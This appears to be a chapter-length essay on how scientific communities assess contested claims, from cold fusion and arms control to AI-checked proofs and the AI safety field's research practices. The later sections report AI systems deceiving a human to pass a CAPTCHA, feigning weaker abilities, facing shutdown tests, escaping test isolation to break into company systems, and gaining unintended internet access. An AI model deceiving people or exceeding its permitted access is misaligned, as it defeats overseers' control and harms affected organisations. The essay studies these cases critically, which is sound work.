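Geologists in the 1920s had good reason not to believe Wegener's theory of continental drift, because the forces he proposed were too weak and the speeds he estimated were wrong. They had less reason to treat drift as unworthy of study, since the fossils and glacial marks still needed an explanation. It is hard to say how much their dismissal delayed progress, because the decisive evidence came from magnetic surveys of the ocean floor and precise dating of young rocks, and neither was available until decades later.

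### Cold fusion

Cold fusion is a useful contrast because most physicists still think its critics were right. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. The palladium absorbed deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and they said it then gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result and most failed. In November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would be a useful source of energy and advised against special funding.

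Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, accuse the panel and the journal *Nature* of acting irresponsibly. They argue that dismissing a claim should require stronger evidence when wrongly dismissing it would do more harm. Because a real cold fusion effect might have provided cheap, clean energy, they say the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against the effect, rather than only whether there was convincing evidence for it. They also blame *Nature* for encouraging ridicule, which made scientists unwilling to look at later results. One of its editors wondered in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have put an end to cold fusion sooner.

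Their best argument is that the failed replications could have missed a real effect. Fleischmann and Pons had not published full instructions, so other laboratories had to guess how to prepare the palladium. The two men also said that only 10 to 20 percent of their electrodes produced excess heat, while a well-known failed attempt at MIT used just one. If 15 percent of electrodes work, a laboratory that tests one has an 85 percent chance of seeing nothing even if the effect is real. It would have to test 19 for a 95 percent chance of seeing the effect at least once.

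Messinger and colleagues quote the case for rejection mainly to criticise it, but it was strong. In ordinary deuterium fusion, each reaction releases about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half of the reactions give off a neutron. One watt of heat should therefore come with

0.5 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 860 billion neutrons a second

which would endanger anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons reported heat on this scale and came to no harm. The panel concluded that the claim would need an entirely new nuclear process. Critics also complained of missing control experiments and of hot spots that could distort the heat measurements, and Fleischmann and Pons had published a faulty radiation measurement.

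The panel was also more careful than the accusation suggests. It supported modest funding for well-designed experiments, and its report acknowledged that even one brief, genuine episode of cold fusion "would be revolutionary". Norman Ramsey, the physicist who co-chaired the panel, had threatened to resign unless it added the preamble containing those words. The preamble also described the regress, in which believers could dismiss any failed experiment as one that had not worked for unknown reasons.

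The principle that high stakes call for a low bar is hard to apply to funding. If success would be worth $1 trillion, a programme that costs $10 million is worth funding even with a one in 100,000 chance of success. Many unlikely energy schemes would pass that test, so a funder also has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The principle is a better argument against mockery, which discourages research without saving money.

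Later work has not settled the matter in cold fusion's favour. From 2015 Google funded about 30 researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect, though they doubted that anyone had yet created the right conditions. The US energy research agency ARPA-E later gave about $10 million to eight projects to find one experiment that works on demand. Messinger and Metzler disclose that they belong to one of the funded teams, and all three think it highly probable that the critics dismissed some interesting science. But supporters of cold fusion are still looking for an experiment that sceptics can repeat, whereas Vine and Matthews gave sceptics a prediction to check in other people's data.

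### Limiting missile defences

Arms-control experts had to convince governments, and no experiment short of a nuclear war could have shown whether they were right. Around 1960 a group of American scientists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, came to the counterintuitive view that a defence against nuclear missiles does not make a country safer. If a country believes it must be able to land 100 warheads in retaliation to deter an attack, and its rival builds defences that can stop 200, it will want 300. In a crisis, the side with defences might also be tempted to strike first, destroy some of its rival's missiles, and rely on its defences to stop the rest.

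Emanuel Adler traced the spread of this idea in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, his contribution to the 1992 special issue that Haas introduced. The experts developed the idea in seminars and summer studies. Some then entered government, including Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to share their view. The experts also put their case to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides met privately. When McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral. A year later his government agreed to discuss limits. The treaty the two countries signed in May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. In Adler's account, the experts supplied the understanding of nuclear war that made this agreement possible.

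Critics of such accounts put more weight on power and bargaining. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American defences would outdo their own, and President Nixon could trade away a programme that the Senate had come within one vote of stopping in 1969. James Sebenius argued in the same special issue that experts who share a view must still build a winning coalition, like any other party to a negotiation. The treaty fits both explanations. Adler's best evidence is that Soviet scientists made similar arguments at home after meeting the Americans, but governments can also borrow an argument to justify what they already want to do.

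The experts also disagreed more than the story suggests. Garwin, who later attacked Weber's results, and the physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1968 that cheap decoys could defeat the defences. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter defended the programme, and in 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America criticised the opponents' calculations.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, cites the treaty as an example of expert influence and lists five conditions that, according to Cross, make experts more persuasive:

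- the issue is uncertain and prominent
- they have access to decision-makers
- the issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals fit existing norms
- they act early, or while the matter is still technical
- they are more credible and united than their rivals

The arms-control experts met the first two conditions and started early. But by 1969 there was a public fight over missile defence, with credible experts on both sides, so the case is weaker evidence that expert consensus matters than that access and timing do.

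It is also unclear whether the experts were right. Both countries kept adding warheads through the 1970s, which one might not expect from the argument for the treaty. Supporters can reply that both countries would have added even more without it. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

### Mathematics that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can now settle some disputes about correctness without relying on a core set of specialists. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, but that may require reading only one page instead of the hundreds in the proof.

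OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication shows how quickly this can happen. The usual way to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proofs established that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n to the power 9/4 is a billion, though these figures leave out constant factors that can make a method useless in practice.

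OpenAI released the faster method on 2 October 2026. By the end of the month, Pass had published a proof that constructs the method explicitly (*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, 2026), and other mathematicians had extended the result, according to Maier (*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). On 24 November OpenAI released the proof that no method can do better, with a Lean version of the result about the exponent. Outsiders rebuilt more than 250,000 lines of Lean and ran them through two separate checking programs, which both accepted the proof (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). The audit was complete by 5 December, 11 days after the release. Formal checking matters because AI-generated proofs can be wrong. In October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts without Lean versions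 after a sign error came to light.

Researchers have taken longer to understand the November paper. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found a second major result in it, which OpenAI had not pointed out. The result implies that any circuit of simple logic gates that tests whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Nobody had proved such a bound for this kind of problem before. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said researchers did not yet understand how the model had reached the bound.

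Mathematicians had already warned of this gap in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. Traditionally, a solution to a famous problem brought new ideas, which mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies announce solutions too fast for this to happen, and that producing true-or-false answers in bulk could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. In their view, mathematicians have adopted a result only when they can explain it and build on it.

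Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding also matters in practice, because people who lack it cannot work out what they need to ask. Zamir and Williams's discovery supports this, since only people who knew the field could see that the second result mattered.

Others think the declaration draws the line in the wrong place. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), Pachter agrees that the companies' goals differ from the medallists' but argues that mathematicians have not lived up to the ideal either.

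The declaration's warning about lasting harm is a prediction, and the matrix results are evidence both for and against it. Pass turned part of OpenAI's argument into a simpler and more general method within weeks, which is the kind of work the medallists want to protect. But he chose a famous result, and mathematicians may not give hundreds of lesser ones the same attention.

When AI speeds up some stages of research, the remaining stages are likely to become the bottleneck. In mathematics, Lean can do much of the checking, which leaves explanation as the slow step. In an experimental science, checking may still be the slow step. A chemist has to prepare each electrode and measure its heat, however quickly an AI suggests the next one.

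## How the AI safety community produces, checks and passes on findings

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for instance by escaping human control. An experiment on a language model may take only days, but a journal or conference takes months to review the resulting paper, so checking is often the slow step here too. Researchers have responded by building their own ways to publish and criticise work, mostly outside universities.

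### Laboratories, forums and funders

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 magazine article, describes the main ways the field produces and shares research. Much of the research takes place inside companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the computing power and access to their own models. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research do much of the rest. Researchers often post papers as preprints, before any formal review, or publish on LessWrong, a web forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Many newcomers enter the field through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

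A small circle of donors pays for much of the work outside companies. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $205 million to groups concerned with advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which if anything gives the magazine a reason to be gentle with the field.

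In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published an ethnography of this community, the first close study of it. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, they examined how the community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, the distant future and threats to human survival had merged into one epistemic community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group on AI risk, take career advice from people in the same network, find a job at an AI company and then follow safety research on the network's forums. Members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching people who make decisions about AI.

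Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community holds together, but not how often it is right. They did not examine any other community in the same depth, so their evidence can't show that AI safety recruits people or settles arguments differently from other young fields. The community has become larger and less isolated since the study. Safety research is now popular with computer science students, and the British and American governments employ safety researchers.

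### The charge of insularity

The magazine Transformer's main criticism is that people in the AI safety community can mistake groupthink for truth because they fund, employ, befriend and date one another, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. For example, a researcher who wants to join the Alignment Forum has to earn the trust of existing members, even if they already have a job in alignment (the study of how to make AI act in accordance with human values). Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his new team, told Transformer that applicants he already knew were much easier to assess.

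One possible result is duplicated work. Some researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, ignore academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. Another possible result is crowding. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Kitcher's chemists left a crowded method because they had a better chance of a prize elsewhere, but a researcher who leaves a topic that the main funders favour may lose her grant.

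Some findings made inside AI companies may never be published. A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named, said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If he is right, readers see only a selection of the company's research, much as the policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model saw only a selection of real studies.

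Defenders of the field's habits argue that formal review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Formal review is also less reliable than it looks. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, each rejected about half of those the other accepted. But journals also find reviewers the researcher doesn't know, and a researcher who skips formal review has to find them some other way.

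The second reply is that outsiders were not interested. The AI professor David Krueger says that until recently most academics regarded concern about alignment as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their attitude to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. This helps explain how the isolation began, but it is a weaker reason to continue it now that universities are interested. In a 2023 forum post, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

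The third reply is that forums provide quick and detailed criticism. Transformer agrees that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host good-faith discussions rarely seen in traditional venues. The forums meet Longino's requirement of a recognised place for criticism, but they do less to expose assumptions that nearly all their users share.

Most of this evidence is testimony. The size of the grants and the rules of the forum are documented, but the claims about groupthink and censorship come from people who agreed to talk to a journalist, some of them anonymously. The Transformer article does not compare the reliability of findings from inside and outside the social circle, a comparison Danchev and colleagues did make for drug research. It therefore gives good reason to suspect a problem but does not show how much harm the problem does.

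### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The most famous of the apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded her best moments. Suppose a chimpanzee who knows 100 signs makes 10,000 two-sign combinations at random. Each of the 10,000 possible pairs will turn up once on average, so an observer who records only the apt ones will have an impressive list.

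The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast for teaching apes sign language and raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He documented every interaction and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, and that his famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published the findings.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming, much of which relies on anecdotes. For instance, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model hiring a worker through TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. Later accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

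Other studies lack a suitable control. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They presented this as evidence that models can hide their abilities, but a model that was just following instructions would do the same. In shutdown experiments, a model may be told both to finish a task at all costs and to switch itself off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as often over desserts, the shutdown result would show that it handles contradictory instructions badly rather than that it has a drive to survive.

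The critics also object that the field has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and that papers too readily describe models as pretending or understanding. They point out that a small, overlapping group of authors, who expect very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers. As far as the critics could tell, none of the main studies they cite had passed formal peer review.

The criticisms of method are the strongest part of the paper, because anyone can check them against the studies. However, Summerfield and colleagues chose their examples rather than surveying the field, and they acknowledge that some studies of scheming are well designed. Their suggestion of groupthink is only an inference from who wrote the studies.

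How much a missing control matters depends on the claim. A control is essential for a claim about how often models will misbehave in ordinary use, but one well-documented failure is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard always works. One of the criticised papers described its result as only an "existence proof". However, later writers can drop such caveats, as happened with the claim about beta amyloid in muscle disease.

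Some newer evidence comes from a real incident rather than invented stories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes models that got past the controls isolating them during tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident is better evidence that models can escape their controls than that they have secret goals.

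Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does safety research itself. Their paper is therefore also evidence that the field can produce its own critics, at least when they don't share an employer with the people they criticise.

### Two camps and their methods

The AI ethics community, which studies harms such as unfair decisions by algorithms, is a neighbour of the AI safety community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways the two communities deal with each other. They can try to discredit each other, avoid each other, share conferences while talking past each other, or face their disagreements and look for problems to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last.

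To find such problems, they compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from two peer-reviewed conferences. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted only to safety, so they added papers from 35 organisations and various individuals to an existing collection. The lack of such a conference is stronger evidence than any interview that the field developed outside the usual academic channels.

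The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that have already happened, and the safety papers with risks that more capable AI might bring. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, though they may mean different things by "transparency" in their abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, which rarely have the bibliographic details such an analysis needs, so their analysis omits much of the safety research that appears on the forums. Their data show where the two fields might start to cooperate, but not whether cooperation would improve anyone's conclusions.

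The camps also differ over what counts as good evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, such as experiments on whether users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Researchers from all disciplines considered this work valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less across disciplines. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants, and many researchers also reported tension with their mentors or institutions.

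Bo and colleagues cite explainable AI, a field that developed ways for AI systems to give reasons for their answers, as a warning. Its researchers assumed that explanations would help people use AI well. Others tested this on people and found that explanations can make users rely on AI too much and make worse decisions. A safety tool could fail in the same way if nobody studies its intended users.

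These results are the opinions of an unusual group. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and 71 percent of the respondents were academics. The interviewees volunteered, so they were probably more interested in research on people than their colleagues were. Company researchers who never attend such a conference might value research on people even less.

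### A proposed code of norms

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for the field, including independent verification and stating uncertainty explicitly. He argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even in rare cases or under attack. For example, a model that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time has an excellent average, but safety researchers need to know what it does in the other 0.1 percent of cases.

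Navaie tested part of the case for the code on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for openness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. A sample of ten leaves much uncertainty. For a count of zero, the 95 percent interval that Navaie uses has an upper limit of

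1.96² / (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 28 percent

so he concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

That conclusion is probably right, but the pilot is weak support for it. Navaie did all the coding himself. A new paper can also rarely cite a replication of its own result, because other teams usually attempt one only after the paper appears. A better test would count replications published later and apply the same standard to other areas of machine learning. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder, but it will still cover only alignment research.

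Navaie acknowledges that whoever adopts the code first is at a disadvantage, like the careful lab in Smaldino and McElreath's model, which publishes less than its careless rival. He therefore wants conferences and funders, as well as laboratories, to apply it. His proposal has four levels of disclosure because publishing everything could reveal trade secrets or help someone do harm.

### Safety policies: from a proposal to law

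Some of the AI safety community's ideas have spread quickly. In September 2023 the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". In such a policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it can handle safely and when it would stop developing or releasing more capable models until its protections improve. Anthropic published one the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies by May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy.

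The idea went from proposal to law in about two years, partly because the people who promoted it knew both sides. The evaluation team became METR, an independent non-profit. According to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers had worked at leading AI companies. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Arms-control experts entered government in a similar way. These close ties probably helped the field's ideas spread, though they also make outsiders doubt its independence.

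Companies may also have adopted voluntary policies out of self-interest, since these can reassure the public and might delay stricter rules. As with the missile treaty, either persuasion or self-interest could explain the same events.

The idea became weaker as it was adopted. The original proposal was about when a company should stop, but the California law lets each company choose its own thresholds and how to respond to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows how one company's policy works in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The policy had a real effect because it required stronger safeguards at that level, but OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests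 and decided what the results meant. A month later OpenAI called for common rules on transparency and stronger public bodies to test models before release.

### Safety cases: borrowing from other industries

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and other hazardous industries have used safety cases for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases and get them accepted by a regulator.

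According to Navaie, the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby adapted the method to AI in 2024, and Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did so in 2025. The people who brought the method to AI therefore included specialists from an older field as well as AI researchers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

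An incident may have done more than argument to cause this. One of OpenAI's most capable models had gained limited access to the internet, so OpenAI had paused training of those models when the September guidelines came out. Britain's offshore rules also followed an incident, though that one was a disaster and far worse.

Much of the original method is hard to apply to AI. In commercial aviation, the target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate that by testing alone, because 95 percent confidence would require about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers rely instead on long records of how parts fail and on backups that fail independently. Navaie points out that alignment researchers have no comparable failure records, no complete list of the ways a model can fail, and no assurance that the next model will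 behave like the last. OpenAI concedes that its safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The other thing lost is the outside regulator, which has to accept an offshore operator's argument before work can start. A company that sets its own rule can also relax it.

### Checking a company's secrets

Safety policies and safety cases both depend on evidence that companies hold, and METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how far an outsider can check that evidence. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A rapid acceleration could leave less time to make each new model safe.

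METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, from a combined index of test scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

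Readers can't judge for themselves which of these figures is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

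METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether important findings depended on the missing material, so Anthropic could not hide that it had redacted something. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This disclosure is a useful safeguard because people who know that someone has selected the evidence can allow for it, but they still have to trust METR about what the missing evidence implies.

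An earlier Anthropic document shows what readers can miss without such a check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

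The measurements were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public sentence may have been true, but it gave readers more confidence than its writers had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low. It also concludes that the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

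METR has been willing to criticise the companies it depends on. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it model access and computing credits. A company that disliked a review could offer less access next time, and METR's critical reviews are only limited evidence that this risk never influences its work.

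The finding also lost its qualifications as it spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks and METR's remark that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The number still comes from one team's reading of evidence that almost nobody else has seen, however many people repeat it.

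A second team with the same access could analyse the evidence separately, as the four groups did with the black hole data. The public still couldn't inspect the evidence, but would learn whether the two teams reached the same conclusion. The teams might well disagree, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

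## Whether research agendas on AI risk neglect these questions

A second team at Anthropic could check METR's estimate, but its report would not show whether governments or rival companies act on what they read. Some people in AI safety think the field rarely studies what others do with its findings. They point to its research agendas, in which organisations or groups of authors state which questions researchers should study. They say these agendas concentrate on AI systems and neglect the people who have to hear of a danger, believe in it and respond.

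### Two subjects that sound alike

This complaint often merges AI's effects on reasoning with the uptake of findings about AI risk. The first subject is whether AI makes people and institutions better or worse at forming accurate beliefs. The second is how the findings spread, whom they persuade and who adopts them. Suppose researchers discover that a flattering chatbot makes some users more certain of their delusions. The harm to those users' judgement is an effect of AI on reasoning, while uptake concerns whether the company's engineers hear of the study, believe it and retrain the chatbot.

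A field can thoroughly study how AI affects people's reasoning and still ignore whether institutions act on what they know, or the reverse. Hundreds of papers on AI-written propaganda and flattery would not explain why a company left a known flaw in its product. The two subjects are connected, since officials who rely on a misleading chatbot may also misjudge evidence about AI's risks.

### What two agendas ask for

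An agenda can neglect a subject to different degrees. It may omit the subject, mention it as a problem or a goal without proposing research on it, or include research questions about it without committing staff or money to answering them. In the comparison below, a research question is a request for a study that could teach people something about the subject. Urging companies to adopt good practices counts only as a mention.

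In 2024, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, made 15 proposals for studying AI together with the people and institutions around it. Most of them grew out of a workshop in Berkeley the year before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a larger document. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, among them staff of AI companies and government institutes, and Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers. The two agendas compare as follows, with the words that decided each entry:

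| Subject | Curtis and colleagues | *2026 Singapore Consensus* |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on reasoning | Research question: "characterize what manipulation is" | Research question: "prevent and measure sycophancy" |
| Uptake: spread | Research question: "incentives of potential whistleblowers" | Mention: "shared incident reporting" |
| Uptake: persuasion | Research question, in part: "coming to robust agreement on AI governance questions" | Mention: "broader risk-awareness, public education" |
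| Uptake: adoption | Mention: "incorporating these evaluations in deployment decisions" | Research question: "absent or insufficient application of safeguards" |
| Staff or money for any of these | None committed | None committed |

Both agendas touch on both subjects, but some of the entries on uptake rest on only a sentence or two. The Singapore contributors write that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and they ask researchers to find out why organisations fail to apply safeguards. They also ask how the results of outside audits can inform decisions. These are good questions about adoption, but none of the report's 13 main subsections deals mainly with uptake. The closest is about safety inside organisations, and describes how a company that finds worrying behaviour in a model might act quickly or might play it down to focus on other priorities. The contributors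 also ask for secure ways to let outside authorities see how companies use AI internally, which would count as research on spread under a looser rule.

The gap is clearest on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, where the contributors themselves think the main obstacle is getting people to adopt common standards. They consider the science fairly mature, and they recommend shared filters for training data, tools that detect such images, and labels that record where an image came from. They ask for research on better tools and on measuring the harm, but not on why companies have not adopted the tools that exist.

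This is because the report covers technical research and leaves out research on AI policy. That is reasonable if others do the policy research. But the contributors doubt that scientific progress is "even the main bottleneck" in managing AI's risks, so it is important to know who is studying the other bottlenecks.

Curtis and colleagues gave more attention to spread and persuasion. They asked what keeps employees who know of a danger inside an AI company from speaking up, and which kinds of support, such as a legal defence fund or advice on staying anonymous, would help them most. They also proposed experiments on which forms of deliberation lead to lasting agreement about how to govern AI, with results that officials could use. These experiments would cover only part of persuasion, because people can agree on how to govern AI without agreeing on how dangerous it is. Another proposal, to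 improve public understanding of AI through interactive tools and courses, includes no test of whether people's beliefs become more accurate. Curtis and colleagues admitted that they overlooked research on the beliefs and values behind particular ways of developing AI. Those beliefs probably affect whether a developer takes a warning seriously.

Two agendas are a very small sample. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 report, adds a little more evidence. It also leaves out policy research, but it calls for good ways of "translating research findings into evaluation protocols" that different organisations can share, which is another question about adoption. It drew on agendas from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Dan Hendrycks, among others. But a synthesis can omit a question that appears in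 only one of its sources, so it can't show which subjects each organisation neglects.

The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence still, because neither agenda commits any staff or money. Grant lists and job descriptions would be more informative. Someone could sort a year of grants from the field's largest funders by subject and add up the money for each. A small share for uptake would not prove neglect, since surveying officials costs much less than experimenting on large models, but a share of zero would be harder to defend.

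### Research on AI's effects on reasoning

Many researchers now study how AI affects reasoning, whatever the agendas leave out. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for three ways AI could make society worse at forming accurate beliefs. AI can persuade and manipulate people, either by design or, as with flattery, by accident. People can hand so much of their thinking over to AI that their own abilities decline. People and AI systems can also learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. Yang and colleagues think these effects are likely to amplify one another. For example, people who have stopped checking claims for themselves are probably easier to manipulate.

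The review has 30 authors, including Kobi Hackenburg and Thomas Costello, who worked on the large persuasion experiments with chatbots, and Casper, who was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore report. So people close to the agendas are studying the subject, even though the agendas give it little space.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how the range of ideas might narrow. AI agents that gather and write up information add to the material that other agents learn from. If one agent publishes a mistaken news report and others repeat it, a reader may mistake the repetition for confirmation. If most agents also search for and weigh evidence in the same way, their users may come to share blind spots, as simulated research teams did when they all took advice from one AI.

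Yang and colleagues link this work to uptake by suggesting that humanity's ability to deal with any large risk may depend on how well its institutions withstand these effects. That is a good reason to study AI's effects on reasoning, but it does not help identify the warnings about AI that officials already ignore, or explain why they ignore them.

### AI tools for better reasoning

Other researchers and non-profits want to use AI to improve reasoning. One design would let readers trace any claim in a news article or a chatbot's answer through its citations to the original data, and see the main objections to it. This tool could have shown researchers how few papers with data supported the claim about beta amyloid in muscle disease.

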